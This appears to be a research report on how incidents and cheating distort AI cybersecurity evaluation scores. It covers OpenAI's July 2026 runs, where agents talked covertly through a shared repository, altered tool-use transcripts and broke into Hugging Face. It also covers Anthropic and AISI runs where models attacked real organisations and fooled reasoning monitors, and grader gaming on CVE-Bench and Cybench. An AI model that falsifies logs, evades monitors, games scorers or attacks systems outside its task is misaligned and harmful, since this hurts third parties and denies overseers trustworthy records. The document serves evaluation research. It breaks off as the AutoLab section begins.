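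OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements might be true if OpenAI means attempts to change entries after the fact, or if its monitors use a different record from the one METR read. OpenAI does not clarify this in its report. METR's claim is more specific and includes examples of expected and actual output, so testers should not assume that the July transcripts are accurate throughout.

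The alterations probably had little direct effect on the scores, because the scorer apparently did not read transcripts. But they make the scores harder to correct now. If OpenAI applied the missing second check to the old transcripts, the judge would be reading records that some agents had tried to falsify. The transcripts also include the agents' reasoning, which METR found no evidence of agents manipulating, so a judge could check the recorded actions against an agent's stated plans.

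### Carry-over through training

OpenAI's new repository removed the old messages, but OpenAI says it had trained the internal research model while agents had the earlier message board and internet access. In some training runs, agents wrote notes into shared systems, and other agents found them and began to cooperate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes this probably made the idea of using the repository as a message board more obvious to the model in July.

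A habit that the model learned in earlier runs is a less familiar kind of carry-over. Testers can't delete it from a server as they would a leftover password, because the model brings it to every new server. The July agents had an empty repository but were already inclined to look for other agents in it.

OpenAI supports this explanation with a review of the model's reasoning during one of the training runs. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

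That evidence is suggestive, but it does not show how much the training mattered. OpenAI does not describe comparing the model with a version trained without the board, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The agent that founded the main board in July did not know about the board that other agents had started a few hours earlier. It may have been following a habit learned in training, but it could also have thought of the idea without such training, because it could see traces of other agents' activity in the repository.

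A learned habit of looking for other agents does not by itself make a model's score wrong. A test is partly meant to measure what the model learned in training, and an agent that looks for others but finds none still has to solve the task alone. But the habit makes any remaining connection between runs more likely to affect the results, so testers of such a model have to block communication during the runs as well as clear the server before they start.

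On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found digital keys and code in the repository, left over from the earlier activity, and used them to regain administrator access. A test that recorded only the outcome would credit the second model with a break-in that depended partly on the first model's work.

### Gaps in METR's evidence

METR's investigation covered agent behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR says the removed information was not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. But the removed information included quantities that a reader would need to interpret a score, such as the size of the agents' budgets.

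The choice of transcripts is a bigger obstacle to measuring capability. OpenAI selected almost all of them by searching for agents that had used the board. This was reasonable for investigating how the agents cooperated, but it left METR without a comparison group of agents that ran the same model with the same task and budget but worked alone. Even with such a group, testers would have to account for agents on harder tasks being more likely to join the board.

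The records of the agents that did join are fairly complete. METR took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to the agent that probably did. It concludes that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with the rest missing mainly because of resets and transcripts that end early. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained about 30% of the relevant activity. METR discovered the altered transcripts only on its third visit.

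The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found several errors in the analysis and expects that others remain. It also found that these AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and METR cannot rule out that it gave misleading answers. Message counts are probably more reliable than judgements about an agent's motives or how difficult its achievements were.

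### What one agent could have done alone

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run. For example, the agents learned part of the command that starts the scorer and built easier versions of many targets. They never found a general way to fool the judge they expected to face. METR adds that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without further experiments.

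These achievements support the claim to different degrees. A lone agent cannot learn how the scorer treats its answer and then use that information, because its run ends before the answer is scored. Having more than one run removes this limit, even if each agent is very weak. The limit does not apply to building an easier target. There, the comparison depends on how long one agent would need, which no one can tell from transcripts of agents that were sharing their work.

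*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* shares an author with an article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The article argues that hacking Hugging Face did not require a jump beyond the known abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. In earlier tests by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products. Many of those cases involved chaining exploits, as the July agents did. Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities had also shown very large leaps for Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

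OpenAI's first announcement of the incident called it unprecedented, referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and described the internal model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. These descriptions are compatible, since one model can be more capable than another of the same scale. We can't tell from either description how much more a single agent running the new model can do than one running GPT-5.6 Sol.

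METR's view and the Epoch AI argument can both be true. Each step of the attack may have been within the known abilities of one agent, even if no agent working alone could have completed the whole attack that quickly. Earlier tests make the individual steps less surprising, but they do not show that one agent could have completed all of them within a given budget.

The transcripts allow some steps to be traced to individual agents. According to METR, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords and carried out the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent was the first to run its own commands there, after reports of the earlier success had spread on the board. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to "an instance" of the internal model, which could mean a single agent. If one agent carried out the whole chain, that would be stronger evidence of individual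 capability. But OpenAI's more detailed account describes separate runs reproducing techniques and sharing passwords, which fits METR's version better.

Copying is easier than discovery, which affects how much credit each model deserves. A GPT-5.6 agent also ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but OpenAI says it reproduced an exploit that another agent had already used. Another GPT-5.6 agent used a password from the board to read protected data. These actions show that GPT-5.6 can use what other agents find, but they are weaker evidence that it would have found the same things itself.

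The number of agents also makes the first success hard to interpret. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness and 700 try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. Once one agent posts the result, the others no longer have to find the weakness themselves. The attack is therefore good evidence of what several hundred connected agents can do, but much weaker evidence of how often a single agent would succeed.

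### Changes at OpenAI and the case for a rerun

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It later removed the package repository from this research environment. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls on each sandbox and on the surrounding computer cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. Other changes include tools for halting evaluations quickly and automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

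Removing the repository closes the channel that the July agents used. Isolating the remaining services matters just as much for measurement, because agents could communicate through any service that lets one run read what another has written. OpenAI presents the changes as improvements in security, monitoring and alignment, and its technical report does not discuss whether the July scores need correcting.

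After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, this rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products instead of the simpler research setup. This suggests that the choice of harness strongly affects the risk of interference. However, the evaluation measures what a model tends to do, and a model that stays within its task may be just as capable of writing exploits as one that does not.

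To estimate individual capability, OpenAI would need to rerun the tasks with agents that cannot communicate and a scorer that checks how they solved each task. This is difficult for the main model in the incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that even its own researchers could not use it. GPT-5.6 Sol remains available, so its individual capability is easier to retest. OpenAI reported 30.3% for it in September, and readers need to know whether that figure comes from isolated runs or from the July runs that shared a repository.

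## Anthropic and UK AISI: tests that reached real systems

The agents in OpenAI's July runs shared a server inside OpenAI. In tests by Anthropic and AISI, agents shared the public internet, and some attacked systems unrelated to their tasks. Anthropic did not know its agents were online, while AISI had connected its agents on purpose. In both cases, the score of an affected run is hard to interpret.

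### Two investigations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the model broke into real organisations' systems. In four of the six, it attempted the same task and attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments Anthropic was using.

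This first search missed some transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, one existing and one new. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

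### What the affected runs measured

The four Anthropic runs that hit the same real company used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the task had nearly the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then spent most of its last 260 actions on the real company. The flag wasn't on the real company's systems, so breaking into them could not complete the task. A failing score is fair for the first 1,800 actions, but the rest of the run provides almost no information about the task.

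Testers should not give credit for the break-in either. The real site lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit, according to *Addressing Recent Incidents* by Irregular, the contractor. AISI had a wrong-target run too. In its most serious case, the agent had apparently mistaken an unrelated software project for part of the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

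In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, but the run continued. Nearly two thirds of the model's actions came after the task had become unsolvable. When Anthropic replayed the run with an option to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. If the original test had included that option, the scorer could have recorded a broken task instead of an ordinary fail.

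In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. Its abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and it tried to give up seven more times. Scoring the run as a failure is fair, since a more careful attacker would not have disabled the target. The run's time and cost figures are too high, because the harness kept it going after the agent tried to stop.

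False descriptions of the environment distort results in several ways. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, and got the wrong answer. An agent that trusted the prompt would not have used those tokens. AISI misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, although one did. An agent that accepts such a prompt and stops will fail a solvable task, and its score will understate its capability.

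A bad description can also make a test confuse skill with willingness. Anthropic built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If such actions earned a pass, the newer models would look less capable because they were willing to take them less often.

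Small changes in wording had large effects. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, adding one line stating that a host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its package by the original route. In Rubin's terms, runs with and without that line receive different versions of the treatment, so testers should not average their results.

Anthropic's later experiments give reason to doubt its July suggestion that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept its agents off the internet. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. OpenAI (2026) adds that AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, though it did not explain how agents could use the internet.

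### Traces on public services

Testers can reset their own machines after a run, but not a public website. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had come across accounts at the real company with names such as "ctf@example.com", which other AI instances had probably left. The agent also deleted a user account, so the site would have been different for any later run that reached it.

AISI also saw carry-over between agents. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in that run therefore depended partly on which other models AISI was testing.

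### Dropping, rescoring and rerunning

Correcting a score by dropping every run that went wrong can make it less accurate. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of runs. Testers run the agent 100 times, and in 20 of those runs something goes wrong that prevents a pass. The expected score depends on why those 20 runs went wrong.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score if agents strayed only after failing | Score if the fault struck at random |
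|---|---|---|
| Count them as fails | 30% | 24% |
| Drop them | 37.5% | 30% |
| Rerun only those 20 | 36% | 30% |
| Repair the test and rerun all 100 | 30% | 30% |

If agents stray only when they are already stuck, dropping their runs removes only failures. Rerunning only those 20 gives stuck agents a second chance that the others don't get. Irregular reports that its incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often hundreds of turns in, so wrong-target runs probably belong in the middle column. Rerunning the whole task is the only treatment that gives the right answer in both cases.

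Where a full rerun is too expensive, the treatment should follow the cause:

- **Drop** runs in which the testers' own fault made the task impossible from the start, since the agent never had a chance.
- **Rescore** any pass that relied on an outside system as a fail by the intended route. When a target shuts down at a fixed time, count only successes before that time, for every run of the task. The 24-hour shutdown would then give a valid 24-hour success rate.
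- **Report separately** any run that used another run's leftovers or had a misleading prompt. Separate figures for AISI's correct and misconfigured prompts would help show how much the prompt mattered. It can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even with the instructions they needed.

Wrong-target runs should stay in the main score as failures, with a range to show the uncertainty. AISI's counts imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. If ten of the other 34 runs had passed and none of the nine had, the score would be 23% with the nine counted as failures and 29% with them excluded. If all nine would have passed on a sound test, the score would be 44%.

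Testers also need a reliable way to identify the affected runs, and the agent's own explanations are not enough. In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, but the company has since withdrawn this claim as too strong. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the tool outputs from its run one at a time, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Records of the network addresses each run contacted are a better way to identify affected runs.

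### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and ten in 122 is about one in 12. These rates don't show that AISI's agents were nearly 2,000 times more likely to misbehave.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they worked. The most serious attempts AISI counted failed.

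The totals also differ. Anthropic's 141,006 covers the cybersecurity runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The trade publication BTW Media points out that this number is the scope of a review, not the basis for a general failure rate. AISI's 122 runs came from one evaluation on difficult ranges, where every agent had internet access. AISI later searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further case as serious. Dividing the seven known runs by that larger total would make the rate nearly 3,000 times lower, although no model had behaved differently. The rate depends too heavily on how widely the testers searched to be a property of the model.

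Even within AISI's test, the models are hard to compare. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. Those five had about nine runs each, too few to show that any of them would always stay in scope. AISI also found that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent observations.

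A single run can also make a model look more cautious than it is. In its July report, Anthropic credited its newest model with stopping once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### One contractor, several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents involved environments built by Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta has confirmed a similar case, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an article in the cybersecurity news site The Record. Irregular told The Record that the three developers had encountered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and declined to say whether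 any other clients had. Neither The Record nor Irregular's own post links a Google incident to this fault, since The Record's list does not include Google and the post names no customers. AISI's incident is separate, since AISI ran that evaluation itself and opened the connection deliberately.

Irregular also says that the public disclosures all stem from one evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one.

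For measurement, the shared cause matters more than the number of incidents. Write developer j's score as

Sⱼ = cⱼ + b + eⱼ

where cⱼ is the model's individual capability, b is the error from the shared environment and eⱼ is the error particular to that developer's test. Averaging over more developers reduces the effect of eⱼ but leaves b unchanged. If each kind of error is typically 5 percentage points and the two are independent, one developer's score is typically off by 7.1 points. The average of three developers' scores is still off by 5.8, and no number of developers brings that below 5. Agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between tests from three different suppliers.

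The open connection probably added very little to b. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, too few to change the average for a whole suite much. An unsolvable task in the same environment would distort the results far more, because it would affect every developer in every run. The open connection went unnoticed from January to July, which shows how long a shared fault can last.

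Comparisons between models are more reliable if the shared error, b, affects each model equally, because it then cancels out. Irregular usually tests a new model alongside an older baseline, which helps. But the models differed in how readily they went outside the test, so the error may not affect them equally.

### Names that no outsider can register

Irregular normally checks that its invented names don't match a real company or website. It missed this match because the domain was not widely known, and it now plans to repeat the check before each run. Woodward points out that repeating the check helps only with domains that become relevant after the test is designed.

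The name behind the Mythos 5 incident would also have passed a repeated check, because it matched nothing real. A document in that task mentioned a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent was free to register the name.

A stricter rule would allow only names that no outsider can register. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as .test and .invalid, and certain blocks of network addresses, for purposes like this. On a public software registry, testers would have to register the name themselves.

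The main objection is that an address ending in .invalid reveals that the target is fake, and an agent that knows this may behave differently. Testers can instead buy normal-looking domains, which nobody else can take over during the test. The objection is weaker for tests like Anthropic's, where the prompt already described the environment as a simulation. It matters more when testers want to know how a model would behave towards a real company.

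Reserving the package name on PyPI could also make the task unsolvable. Anthropic thinks publishing the missing package may have been the intended solution. If so, testers who reserve the name would need to supply a private copy of the registry where the agent could publish under that name.

Controlling names would not prevent every wrong-target run. One model in Irregular's tests went to a site whose name only somewhat resembled the fictional one, and the AISI agent found the unrelated software project through a keyword search.

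## CVE-Bench and Cybench: passes earned by unintended routes

An agent can stay close to its assigned task and still pass without the skill under test, for example by finding the answer on a website or satisfying the scorer in a way the designers did not foresee. These passes are the source of f in the identity S = s·c + f. Much of the evidence on how common they are comes from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit publicly known flaws (CVEs) in web applications.

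### CAISI's search through old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its past transcripts for passes earned by unintended routes and published the results in late 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone.

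CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer and that it would not have in the real situation. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task was meant to require. Contamination can happen without an internet connection. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Earlier runs can leave answers behind in the same way.

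CAISI used several AI models to review the transcripts and combined their verdicts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the reviewers raised many false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, where designers hide flags in many different places. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. This removed false alarms but did not find cases the reviewers had missed, so the results of 0.3% for Cybench and 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench are lower bounds.

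Each percentage is a share of all the runs CAISI searched for that benchmark, including the failures. Its figures for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, support this reading. CAISI names five models that each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. It found five passes in which a model wrote code to satisfy the tests without fixing the bug, and it reports a rate of 0.2%, which matches 5 out of 2,490. The rates would be higher as a share of passes. For example, if agents passed a quarter of their Cybench runs, 0.3% of runs would be 1.2% of passes.

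The Cybench cases came from agents that searched the web for flags and walkthroughs. CAISI found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for the older o3 and none for any other model. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model guessed at a Cybench flag at least once, and some guessed in most of their runs, but no guess was right, so guessing only used up part of the budget.

CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, some of which ask the agent to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down, so the run passed. Several models found unintended routes, mostly on the same few tasks. If CAISI ran every task equally often, each would account for 6.7% of the score, so a rate of 4.8% is less than a single faulty task would add if every agent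 passed it. The average therefore understates the problem on the affected tasks, where a pass may be almost no evidence that the agent can exploit the intended flaw.

### A much higher rate on Cybench

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating on Cybench. The researchers, from the security company dreadnode, ran each of 22 models once on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges. The agents had web search and, in the baseline condition, no rule against looking up answers. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer checked the transcripts. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating.

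That figure is a share of passes, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% of runs. The same 78 cases are 15.4% of the 506 baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Several differences could explain the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them dedicated search tools, whereas the agents in CAISI's runs had to search with command-line and Python tools. CAISI counted only passes that were due to cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with a sign of cheating in the transcript, even if the agent might have solved the task anyway. CAISI's figure is a lower bound on f in its own tests, and the 15.4% probably overstates f in the dreadnode runs.

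### Two faults in CVE-Bench and their repair

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by the benchmark's developers Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes similar problems in the public version. Two main faults let agents pass without carrying out the intended attack.

Some tasks require the agent to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The scorer checked whether anything had contacted that server, but not what had contacted it, so agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. The developers became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept passing a complex task. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

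Other tasks involve a database attack in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers the data from the delays. The scorer searched the database's logs for a pause command. An agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran, even though the database did not pause and the agent learned nothing. An agent could do this by mistake and believe its attack had worked. The scorer now requires data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

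These falls are probably in percentage points, since the earlier paper on the checklist gives the reduction for CVE-Bench as 33% in absolute terms. They are also maximums, so some agents lost much less. If an agent's score falls from 50% to 40% after a repair, the benchmark has become more accurate and the agent is no worse, so scores from before and after the repairs should not be compared directly.

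Version 2.0 also corrects smaller faults. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success. In another, anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. The web application and the scorer started at the same time, so a run's result could depend on which was ready first.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires

The developers found both main faults with the help of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu and colleagues built the checklist around task validity, which means that a task tests the intended skill, and outcome validity, which means that its scorer recognises success.

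CAISI's definition of cheating covers only false passes. The checklist also covers false failures, so a benchmark with impossible tasks could be free of cheating and still fail the checklist.

To check task validity, the checklist recommends keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and supplying an automatic solver that proves each task can be solved. It also recommends doing trial runs and examining any odd results closely. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible. If agents succeed only on difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut. GPT-4o's repeated success on a hard CVE-Bench task was a warning sign of such a shortcut.

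Outcome validity requires a scorer that inspects a system's state to look for a change too complex to produce trivially. Checking for the pause command failed this requirement because an agent could put the command's text into a log without attacking anything. Extracting a specific piece of data is much harder to fake.

Faults like these are common. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. But a checklist depends on someone thinking of the right loophole. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) built working exploits against benchmarks to measure how serious their flaws were.

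### Attempts and passes in AISI's July study

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is the original source for July 2026 news reports that five leading models had cheated in 8 to 14% of runs. In each task, a model must find a flag in a simulated environment by, for example, exploiting a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to the goal by leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules.

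AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives each model's cheating rate: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to attribute to chance, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

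An AI monitor read each transcript, including the model's reasoning where AISI had it, and flagged any cheating. AISI measured how often the monitor missed cases by testing it on examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

The rates count attempts, including those that failed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) correctly reports them as attempts, while The Decoder writes that GPT-5.4 "cheated" in 14.1% of runs. The study doesn't justify subtracting 14 points from GPT-5.4's score. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no pass earned by cheating. If the review caught every case, f is zero in those results, however often the models tried to cheat.

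Attacks on systems other than the target were among the most common methods. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports them in about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, or roughly 6% of all its runs. AISI counts the machine the model is running on as one of these systems, so many of the attacks may never have gone beyond the test. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while the Claude models more often bypassed the sandbox's limits.

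AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. By contrast, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of five agent benchmarks outside cybersecurity, found that confirmed violations generally increased from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The findings could both be right if stronger models try to cheat as often as weaker ones but succeed more often, because the study looked only at tasks that the models had passed. The study also did not hold internet access constant, so differences in access may explain part of the increase.

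Asking the models would not have given better counts, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of these actions.

### Is finding a loophole a hacking skill?

A reader commenting on the CVE-Bench v2.0 post asked whether these shortcuts are another form of intelligence. This is a fair question in cybersecurity, and ExploitGym's developers took a similar view of the break-ins that their route check rejected.

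Some loopholes require no hacking skill. An agent that contacted CVE-Bench's forbidden server directly was sending an ordinary request to a machine it could already reach. The server existed only to help the scorer detect an attack, and a real company would have no equivalent.

Searching for a published answer is closer to what attackers do, since they also read about known flaws, but a company's network has no published walkthrough. In *CTFusion* (2026), adding web search raised one agent's success rate on an older set of challenges from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that CTFusion also measured a 14.4% success rate on the old challenges and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, but the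 gap is a reason to doubt that a score boosted by lookups would carry over to a new target.

Crashing a server by flooding it with data is a real attack that could do damage, but it takes little skill, and the pass doesn't show whether GPT-4o could exploit the flaw named in the task.

The objection is most convincing when an agent attacks the test infrastructure, because breaking out of a sandbox can be harder than the assigned task. In one of AISI's evaluations, a misconfiguration made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt could have worked against weaker infrastructure. Recording that run as an ordinary fail would leave out important information about the model.

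CAISI's *Background* replies that a solution's validity for measurement depends on whether it violates the evaluator's intent. CAISI can accept that a loophole takes skill and still reject the pass, because people use the score to predict how a model will do on targets without that loophole. A skilled break-out belongs in the report as a separate finding, because if it earns the same point as the intended exploit, a reader can't tell which of the two the model can do.

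CAISI adds that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. A model that crashes the server will outscore an equally skilled model that avoids doing so.

This reply depends on the evaluator having a clear intent and stating it. CAISI found that its own prompts had not always made the intent clear. The old Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up flags, and the old CVE-Bench prompt did not require the agent to use the specified flaw. Under the new CVE-Bench prompt, causing the outcome in any other way counts as a failure. A tester who wants to know whether a model can get in by any means could instead count every route, as long as they tell every model so in the prompt.

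### How the treatment of cheating changes the ranking

CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The table applies three rules to the same baseline runs from Kouremetis and colleagues to show how much this choice affects the results. The last column comes from separate runs in which the prompt told the models to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or solution.

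| Model | Every pass counts | Cheated passes fail | Runs with cheating excluded | Clean passes with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20/23 (87%) | 15/23 (65%) | 15/16 (94%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19/23 (83%) | 8/23 (35%) | 8/8 (100%) | 20/23 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19/23 (83%) | 11/23 (48%) | 11/13 (85%) | 14/23 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19/23 (83%) | 15/23 (65%) | 15/18 (83%) | 17/23 (74%) |
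| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10/23 (43%) | 9/23 (39%) | 9/20 (45%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10/23 (43%) | 2/23 (9%) | 2/10 (20%) | 9/23 (39%) |

Opus 4.8 ranks joint second among the 22 models if every pass counts, eighth if cheated passes count as failures, and first, with 100%, if runs with cheating are excluded. That 100% covers only the eight tasks on which it did not try to cheat. Excluding those runs leaves each model scored on a different set of tasks, probably an easy set for any model that cheats when it is stuck.

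Marking cheated passes as failures keeps the same 23 tasks for everyone, but it can badly understate what a model can do. Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes in the baseline. With one added rule in the prompt, it had 20 clean passes and no cheated ones, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks it had cheated on. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of clean passes, which is useful as a lower bound but would rank Opus 4.8 below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

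Counting the runs separately avoids both mistakes, although it may not produce a ranking. In the baseline, Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes and tried to cheat on the other 15 tasks, so it might have solved from eight to 23 tasks without cheating. GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and tried to cheat on five tasks, which gives a range of 15 to 20. These ranges overlap, so the baseline runs can't show which model is better.

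Rerunning the tasks with clear rules gives more information than any rescoring of the old runs, but one rerun is not enough. A more threatening prompt eliminated cheating by Opus 4.8, but the model passed only 14 tasks. Because each task was attempted only once, some of the difference between 20 and 14 is noise, and some may come from the prompt's wording.

Requiring positive proof of an exploit can also change how models rank. Milner and colleagues reviewed 1,435 attempts by six models on four benchmarks, including Cybench. They gave credit only when the transcript showed the agent exploiting the target before the flag appeared. Depending on the benchmark, 62 to 87% of the recovered flags met this standard. Every model's score fell by a similar amount, 17 to 23%, but the order still changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order.

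Some of the rejected passes were legitimate. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out the flag there in 115 of these cases and recalled it from training in nine. A scorer that requires a visible exploit would fail an agent that solved a cipher in its reasoning, even though solving the cipher was the task.

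## AutoLab and other test suites: state left behind by earlier runs

Agents can also pass a test in an unintended way when it leaves answers or reusable work within their reach. A July 2026 audit of AutoLab, a benchmark outside cybersecurity, shows that the conditions for this can be common.

### What the auditors found in AutoLab

AutoLab consists of 36 long research and engineering tasks for agents, such as writing fast sorting or database routines, searching for efficient algorithms, and training small neural networks.

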